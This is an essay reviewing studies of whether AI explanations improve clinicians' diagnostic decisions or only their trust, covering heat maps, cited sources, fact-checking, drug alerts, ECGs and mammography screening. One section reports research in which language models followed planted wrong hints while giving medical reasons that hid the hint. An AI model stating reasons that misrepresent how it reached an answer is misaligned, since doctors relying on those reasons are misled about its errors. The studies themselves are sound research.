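Dermatologists have names for the signs they look for in a mole, such as an irregular border or several colours. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, tested a system that explains its diagnosis by naming such signs and marking regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted it more than a conventional system and were more confident in their own diagnoses. According to Xu and colleagues, however, the study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy.

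In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up that tracked dermatologists' eye movements, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) did find that explanations raised balanced accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of help without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless lesions that a doctor identifies correctly. A gain of 2.8 points means about six more correct answers in a set of 100 melanomas and 100 harmless lesions.

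This is the clearest case of an image explanation improving specialists' decisions more than a prediction alone did. A dermatologist who reads "irregular border" can check the border in a few seconds, using skills she already has. The average does not show how much of the gain came from accepting correct advice and how much from rejecting wrong advice. The dermatologists looked at more points on the image when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that they were rechecking the lesion before deciding.

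### Advice before or after the clinician's own answer

Clinicians who see an explanation before forming an opinion may base their opinion on it. To test this, Xu and colleagues showed half of their participants the advice before they answered. The other half answered without the advice, then saw it and answered again. To make the effort similar, the advice-first group also answered twice, the second time with the advice hidden.

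Columbia DBMI reports that physicians and laypeople both deferred more when the advice came first, and that the effect on physicians was especially strong when the advice included written reasons. In the preprint, the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when advice with written reasons came first. But the study divided its 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four people. The measure also does not separate deference from difficulty.

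By the second answer, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. Physicians' accuracy differed by two percentage points between the two orders, and the confidence interval allows for a gap of up to nine points. In Everett's trial with GPT-4, clinicians also did about as well whether they or the model went first. Asking for the clinician's answer first gives a hospital the unaided answers it needs to calculate acceptance and resistance rates.

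In a study of eight professional sleep scorers, Kraft and colleagues varied when AI help arrived and whether it was explained. The scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing sleep apnoea. A neural network suggested where the arousals were, either from the start or only as a check on the scorer's finished work. The help was either opaque or transparent, and the transparent version used the same network but also showed its confidence, its cut-off for reporting an arousal, and the data points that had most influenced each suggestion.

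When scorers used the network as a final check, transparent help improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over opaque help. However, the two conditions were not fully comparable, because each used a different patient's recording. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed arousals most heavily, the network alone scored 0.85 on the recording for the transparent check and 0.79 on the one for the opaque check. The scorers also did the transparent check after the opaque one, when they had more practice. They received all the added information together, so the gain may have come from the confidence figures, which would be useful even if the network's reasoning remained unexplained.

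Explanations and final checks both made scoring slower. Most scorers preferred help from the start, which was faster, although checking afterwards gave better counts of arousals. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The scorers saw a chart that ranked the signals by their influence on the network. Abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement ranked highest, but professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The chart should perhaps have made the scorers more cautious. Kraft and colleagues warn that their method can distort the importance of some signals, so the chart does not prove that the network had learned a shortcut, but a developer would have good reason to investigate.

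### Why trust can rise without better decisions

According to reviews of these studies, explanations usually increase clinicians' trust. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical imaging studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations.

| What the studies measured | Assessments | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
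| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for decisions look almost as good as those for trust, but they mix different comparisons. Ud Din and colleagues include studies that compare explained advice with no AI. They cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias.

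An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found a significant rise in trust in four of seven imaging studies, little or no effect in two, and an unclear result in one. Some of these studies asked participants directly whether explanations had increased their trust, and, as with the surveys, it is hard to say no to such a question. One study asked 295 physicians in Taiwan, and in another, 70% of pathologists agreed that their trust had increased.

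Even if explanations do raise a clinician's trust in a system, that trust may not help her decide which of its answers to reject. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Explanations may also increase trust mostly when doctors already agree with the system's diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted the system slightly more when it named the same signs as they had. The correlation was only 0.087, and the team calculated it from images on which dermatologist and system already agreed about the diagnosis. Doctors are likely to be pleased with software that shares their reasons, but in such cases the added trust doesn't change the patient's diagnosis.

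Explanations can make people more confident without making them trust the system more. Nicolson's participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing the explanations, but their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Their willingness to use such software at work fell from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Heat maps also made Xu's physicians slightly more confident, but no more accurate than plain predictions did.

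Written reasons had a more useful effect on the same physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), even when the system was wrong. The experiment gave them no way to act on their doubts, but in a clinic a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

More explanation does not always raise trust. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) showed 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system's advice on breast cancer, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the extra detail had no significant effect on trust, made the system harder to understand, and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand what they see, as participants often did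 in a study of 27 ophthalmologists.

### Differences that might reconcile the results

The studies disagree somewhat less than their headline findings suggest. Heat maps added 0.8 of a point for the neurosurgeons and 1.5 points for Jabbour's clinicians when the model was accurate, and explanations added 2.8 points for Chanda's dermatologists. Only the dermatologists' gain was statistically significant, but all three results are compatible with a small benefit in each group. An experiment with ten clinicians would be unlikely to detect a benefit of that size.

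People with less expertise seem to have more to gain from correct advice, as Gaube's less expert physicians did, but also seem easier to mislead, as Xu's laypeople were. Specialists seem to know enough to judge an explanation, but often don't need one. Chanda's dermatologists may have gained because named signs gave them something specific to check. Jabbour's clinicians had experience treating respiratory failure, but that did not prepare them to recognise bias from the colours on an X-ray.

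The type of explanation may matter as much as who reads it. Ud Din and colleagues favour explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. A doctor can overlook a heat map, but it is harder to read the case for two diagnoses without weighing them. In one study by Cabitza and colleagues (2024), showing 16 readers similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, with ten clinicians, a system that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust it.

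The evidence for this idea is still thin. The largest supporting study the reviewers cite compared heat maps with images altered to show what would have changed the model's answer. The 118 participants strongly preferred the altered images, but they were not medical experts, and Ud Din and colleagues emphasise the results on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

How often the system is wrong also affects which explanations look useful. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on a study in which visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions, and clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. An annotation that only made clinicians more willing to agree with the system could improve their accuracy if the system was usually right. The same annotation could have lowered their accuracy in Jabbour's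 experiment, where half of the predictions came from biased models.

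## Experiments with written reasons and cited sources

A heat map highlights the area of an image that influenced a network's output, but the doctor has to guess what in that area mattered. A language model can give written reasons for a suggested diagnosis and cite a guideline that supports it, so the doctor can compare those reasons with what she knows about medicine and the patient. But in the skin-disease experiment, written reasons influenced laypeople more than any other type of explanation, whether the system was right or wrong.

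### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models normally answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly.

In one test, each model explained its answer in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. If a step had determined the answer, removing its basis should have changed the answer, but this happened for only about 10% of the steps. This suggests that the stated reasons were unfaithful, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes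 a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model might still identify the disorder without the silver hair, even if the hair had influenced its original answer.

The other main test is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint had clearly caused most of these wrong answers, yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their reasons. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but usually followed it anyway.

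Doctors rarely give a model false hints, but they do tell it what they suspect, and the model in Everett's trial tended to repeat those suspicions. If a model also gives medical reasons for a diagnosis it took from the doctor, it is harder for her to recognise that the model is repeating her.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler influence, showing the models worked examples in which option B was always correct. The models then wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of questions. A model can therefore be swayed by one influence that its explanations don't mention and still be largely unaffected by another.

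### How a language model cites its sources

If a doctor asks a language model for a reference without giving it any documents, the model generates the reference the way it generates any other text, so the cited article may not exist. Developers reduce this problem with retrieval. They split guidelines and textbooks into short passages, and a separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the doctor asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the question. The language model writes its answer from these passages and lists the ones it used, and the software links each listed passage to its text.

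*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for skin disease, called CORA. One language model plans the search, fetches the 50 closest passages and checks whether they contain enough to answer the question. If not, it rewrites the search to look for what is missing, for up to three rounds in total. The software then ranks the passages again and gives the best ten to another model, which is instructed to use nothing else.

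Retrieval can also improve the answers. On questions about case reports published after the models' training cutoff, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 37.5% to 60.2%, and that of GPT-5, the strongest, from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA rated the retrieved evidence as sufficient.

### What a citation can prove

A working link lets a doctor confirm that a source supports an answer, but not that the source applies to her patient. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, by Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), includes the case of a 24-year-old woman with a fast heart rhythm (194 beats per minute) and poorly controlled asthma. The standard first drug for this rhythm is adenosine, but it can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma, so the right choice was verapamil. A model could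 cite a genuine guideline passage that recommends adenosine, and a doctor who checked only that passage would find support for the wrong drug.

A citation also does not prove that the model took its answer from the source. The model may have learned the answer in training and then listed a passage that agrees with it. Windisch raises this problem for models that judge from an abstract whether a cancer trial succeeded. The model may recall the trial from its training after seeing only a title or trial number, so a correct judgement does not show that it used the abstract. This matters when guidelines change, because a model that answers from training could give last year's dose and cite this year's guideline.

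The mere presence of a citation may be persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues point to earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. The participants were not experts, and doctors may be harder to persuade.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

When a paragraph has only one citation at the end, the doctor can't tell which of its statements the source supports. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, therefore split each answer into single claims, typically about seven, such as that trastuzumab is a treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer. For each claim, the software searches a database of guidelines again, and a language model uses the retrieved passages to label the claim true or false. The model rewrites any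 claims labelled false, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer. The doctor can see each claim next to the passage that best matches it.

Medical experts judged how well this worked. The method caught 78% of the false claims on the 50 questions the team used to tune it, and between 44% and 52% on three other sets of questions. It rarely flagged a true claim. Answers improved most on questions from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. The checks made 40% of those answers better and 6% worse. They also required about ten times as much text processing as the original answer, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

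A false claim that passes the check looks the same to the doctor as a true one. Splitting an answer can also remove an important condition. For example, "Give metformin if the kidneys work well enough" might become "give metformin", which a diabetes guideline would seem to support even for a patient with kidney failure. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues question whether fully automatic fact-checking suits medicine at all, since matching a claim to the right evidence is hard even for experts.

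Several members of Vladika's team then tested the method's effect on trust. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Claim-by-claim checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional explanations.

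The trial reported effects on trust, but not on decisions or the detection of errors. If the check missed as many false claims as it did in the earlier tests, it could have raised trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

### Forty-six physicians with CORA

Chanda and Wies's team measured physicians' decisions. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin disease and gave each of them 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source names hidden. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own answer.

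The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The physicians accepted right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but both rates depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

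| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had reason to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting passage and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage could have truly supported those wrong answers, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that settles the question.

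The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Its cause is less clear because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Each physician judged the support after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the passage more generously, and her doubt could then explain both the rating and the switch. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so some of those 15 physicians' answers might have changed anyway. Without that comparison, the study also cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the citations rather than from the answers or a second look at the question.

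CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better to copy it every time. They lost 17 correct answers by accepting wrong advice and missed 61 by rejecting right advice. In 33 of those 61 cases, no citation had seemed to them to support CORA. When no citation seemed to support CORA and only one of the two was right, it was CORA in 50 cases and the physician in 25, yet physicians accepted CORA's right answers only a third of the time. Citations can make bad advice convincing, but doctors can also reject good advice because its citations don't convince them.

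### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

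| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain with a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

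Their data support this conclusion for the comparison with the list of five, which may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped thinking of other possibilities, but not for the comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The difference between these two groups came from correct advice, since radiologists agreed with 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasons and with 81% to 90% when they saw a single diagnosis. The radiologists did not give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so this agreement includes diagnoses they would have reached on their own.

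Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also made it more accurate, so the group shown those reasons received better advice as well as fuller explanations. The step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But the reasons had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. This comparison left out some cases in which the advice might have made the most difference. GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, so the experiment could not measure very well how often participants resisted wrong advice.

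### SHAP charts and clinical explanations

For models that use tables of measurements, the usual explanation is a SHAP chart, which scores how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP runs the trained model on different combinations of inputs and averages the change each input makes, as *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains.

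Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion during surgery. It gives a 10% chance with no information about the patient, 30% given only that the patient is anaemic, 20% given only that the operation will be long, and 60% given both. If anaemia is added first, it raises the prediction by 20 points, and the long operation then raises it by 30. If the long operation is added first, it raises the prediction by 10 points, and anaemia then raises it by 40. Averaged over the two orders, anaemia contributes 30 points and the long operation 20, which together account for the rise from 10% to 60%.

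The chart describes the model's behaviour rather than the patient's illness, so it would give anaemia 30 points whether the model had learned something about blood loss or merely how often the hospital's surgeons order blood for anaemic patients. Clinicians may also need help reading it. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* generally liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. But one said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and some wanted the normal range for each measurement so they could tell whether the patient's result was unusual.

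*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested SHAP charts on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP chart or no explanation. Clinicians who accepted more of the advice tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

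The reported result is not broken down by whether the advice was right or wrong. A clinical explanation may be easier to believe than a chart because it gives the kind of reason a colleague would give, even if the model relied on something else.

### Urologists' ratings and visible tool use

Two other studies compared whole systems. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl, Hetz and colleagues asked 30 urologists to assess answers from ChatGPT and UroBot about ten cases of urological cancer. UroBot retrieves passages from urology guidelines and shows a preview of each source. The urologists rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% against 35%), and they trusted it more. Twenty-eight percent of ChatGPT's citations did not exist or were out of date.

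Their trust may have come from the better answers as much as from the citations. *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model* reports an earlier test in which UroBot averaged 88.4% on 200 exam questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, averaged 77.6% without the guidelines.

Yan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 model on its own with o3 as an agent, meaning a language model that can use other software as it works. The agent had tools for searching the literature, analysing images and calculating clinical scores, and it displayed each step and what the tool returned. Three physicians judged the two versions on 315 cases and preferred the agent's reasoning in 84% of them, most often because it cited guidelines or other literature. When they rejected the agent's reasoning, they usually complained that it was circular.

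The physicians also ranked the final answers from both versions of o3 and from GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked o3 with tools first in 24% of the cases it got wrong, and o3 without tools first in 27% of the cases it got wrong. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong, so a top rank does not show that they would have followed the advice. As with UroBot, the preferred system was also more accurate, with 35% of its answers right compared with about 22% for o3 without tools.

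A record of tool use is more faithful than written reasons in that it shows a search that took place. A doctor can read what the search found, much as MYCIN's users could see which rules the program had tried. The record does not show why the model chose that search or how the results affected its answer. The researchers tested an older model because newer ones, such as GPT-5, had stopped showing users these steps in the same detail.

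### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. The largest benefits appear in ratings of trust rather than in decisions. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated all the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. A survey of their opinions alone would have missed that difference.

The studies also varied in whether the advice stayed the same when the explanation changed. UroBot, the agent and the step-by-step version of GPT-4 all gave better answers than the systems they were compared with. Xu's skin-disease experiment kept the prediction constant, and adding written reasons did not make physicians significantly more accurate. Spitzer's matched cases gave a similar result. Better advice may therefore account for much of the benefit credited to explanations.

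How easily a doctor can check an explanation probably matters too, as expected from the argument about the effort of checking. CORA's physicians could compare a short, highlighted passage with a multiple-choice answer, and when they saw no support for the answer, they resisted nearly all the wrong advice. They had much more difficulty with passages that were relevant but did not settle the question, which take expert knowledge to recognise. In practice, a doctor would also have to decide whether the passage applied to her patient, and she might not have a list of possible answers.

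Chanda, Wies and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these effects. Researchers would show physicians right and wrong answers, each with a source that supports it, one that is merely on the same topic, one that contradicts it, or no source. A source could support a wrong answer only if it were itself wrong or out of date, as medical guidelines can be.

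## Studies of systems in everyday clinical use

Studies of installed systems, unlike most experiments, follow doctors treating their own patients, sometimes for years. They can show whether patients did better, but rarely why a doctor accepted or rejected a particular piece of advice. Such evidence is scarce. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance rather than effects on patients. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on clinicians' own reports.

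Rule-based software has the longest record in hospitals, which should show whether readable rules are enough to make doctors rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software checks each order against rules such as "if the patient takes warfarin and the doctor orders this antibiotic, show a warning". The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. These rules are as easy to read as MYCIN's, yet doctors override most of the alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated from earlier studies that doctors override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gave a figure of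 90%.

Many overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or doctors judge overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Some of this variation is probably due to each study setting its own criteria.

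*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers approved 68% of a sample of 496 overrides, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about drugs and doses unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers approved 85 (29%) of the 289 overrides they checked.

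An override rate is hard to interpret unless someone also checks whether the alerts were right. In this invented example, doctors at each of three hospitals override 80 of 100 alerts.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right alerts overridden | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong alerts overridden | 80 | 40 | 60 |

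Doctors at Hospital A judge every alert correctly. Doctors at Hospital B reject two-thirds of the correct alerts, which is under-reliance, and doctors at Hospital C follow only incorrect ones.

Differences between departments can mislead in the same way. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Emergency doctors overrode it 4% of the time, and family and internal medicine doctors 52% of the time. This gap may reflect differences in patients rather than in doctors' attitudes. Across all departments, doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and about 4% of the rest, and family doctors may see more patients who already take them.

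Doctors may also take an alert seriously and still override it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, the most common reason for overriding it was that the doctor planned to measure the blood pressure again. The software counted 283 such responses as overrides, although some of those doctors may have repeated the measurement because of the alert.

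Overriding alerts can still cause harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit, including the true ones. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Hospitals can force doctors to comply with alerts, but this creates other risks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54% and its reminders stopped 1%. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a particular antibiotic with warfarin. The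 alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Almost all the studies in that review still found that alerts improved prescribing, so an alert can be worth having even if doctors usually override it.

### Computer readings of heart tracings

Doctors seem to make the opposite mistake with electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Most ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* explains that traditional programs use criteria written by people. For example, the program reports first-degree heart block if the PR interval, a measure of how long the signal takes to pass through the heart, exceeds 200 milliseconds.

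*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) checked 988 ECGs from Swedish health centres on which the computer program had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The program was wrong on 89. In 77 of those cases the patient's records contained the doctor's own interpretation, and in 36 of the 77 (47%) the doctor had accepted the wrong reading. Doctors started 12 patients on blood thinners because of the mistake, though none had a major bleed on record. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time.

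Hospital doctors caught more of the errors in an earlier study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004). The computer wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 382 patients, and the doctor who ordered the tracing failed to correct the error in 92 of them (24%). In both studies, some of the doctors might have made the same mistake without the computer.

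Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which trainee doctors read ECGs with and without a computer reading. Correct computer readings raised the doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68%, and wrong ones lowered it from 57% to 48%. Radiologists show the same pattern with neural networks. A likely reason is that the ECG machine prints "atrial fibrillation" but not the rule that led to it, so the doctor can't check the rule. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that described in detail how the programs recognise the condition.

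Doctors often correct computer readings of ECGs. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared 159,630 computer readings at a Los Angeles hospital with the doctors' final reports. Doctors had changed 31% of them, and when the computer reported an old or new heart attack in the front wall of the heart, they deleted the finding 45% of the time. The share of reports they changed fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. The hospital installed newer versions of the program over that period, so the readings may have improved, but doctors may also have checked them less carefully, and the rate of changes alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

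### Mammography before and after MASAI

Software for finding breast cancer on mammograms has been sold in the United States since 1998. The early programs, known as computer-aided detection, mostly looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 women's mammograms with and without one of these programs. With the program, they found cancer in 42% of the readings of women who had it, up from 32%. But the program marked nearly three places per woman, and the radiologists wanted to recall 24% of the healthy women for more tests, up from 17%.

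Even the gain in detection disappeared in everyday use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) found that American radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a neural network called Transpara. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading without AI or to a new procedure, in which the network first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The network also marked suspicious areas.

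*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Sánchez summarises an earlier analysis, which gives the detection rates and the workload.

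| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The procedure also cut the number of readings by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but that difference could be due to chance. The team had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than normal, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that replacing most second readings with a network did not make interval cancers much more common, which is a strong result given the work it saved.

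The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because finding a cancer that would never have caused illness raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have found, and some may have been harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

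This is the kind of evidence London asks for, because the trial compared an opaque system with ordinary care on an outcome that matters to patients, without requiring anyone to explain the network's scores. But it did not measure the radiologists' trust separately from the rest of the procedure. Screening with AI found roughly 74 more cancers. The network might have helped radiologists find 74 extra cancers without causing them to miss any, or helped them find 100 extra while its low scores led them to miss 26 they would otherwise have found. A hospital could adopt the procedure in either case, but in the second it could save more lives by finding out when its radiologists defer too much to the network. The good overall results are also compatible with the simulated mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists, because a network that is usually right would rarely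 mislead them.

Cancer detection has also been higher with AI in routine breast screening. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

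### How staff came to trust a sepsis model

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a learned system from Johns Hopkins University that warns of sepsis. At a 285-bed community hospital, it replaced a rule-based alert that appeared whenever a patient showed two standard signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses there after at least six months with the new system.

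All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the old sepsis rule. The rule was simple enough to recite, but it kept issuing alerts for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted for the same blood test every time anyone opened the chart, even after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. Most of the staff could not explain how TREWS worked differently. Some believed it also checked measurements against fixed limits, when it actually combined them into a risk score learned from past patients.

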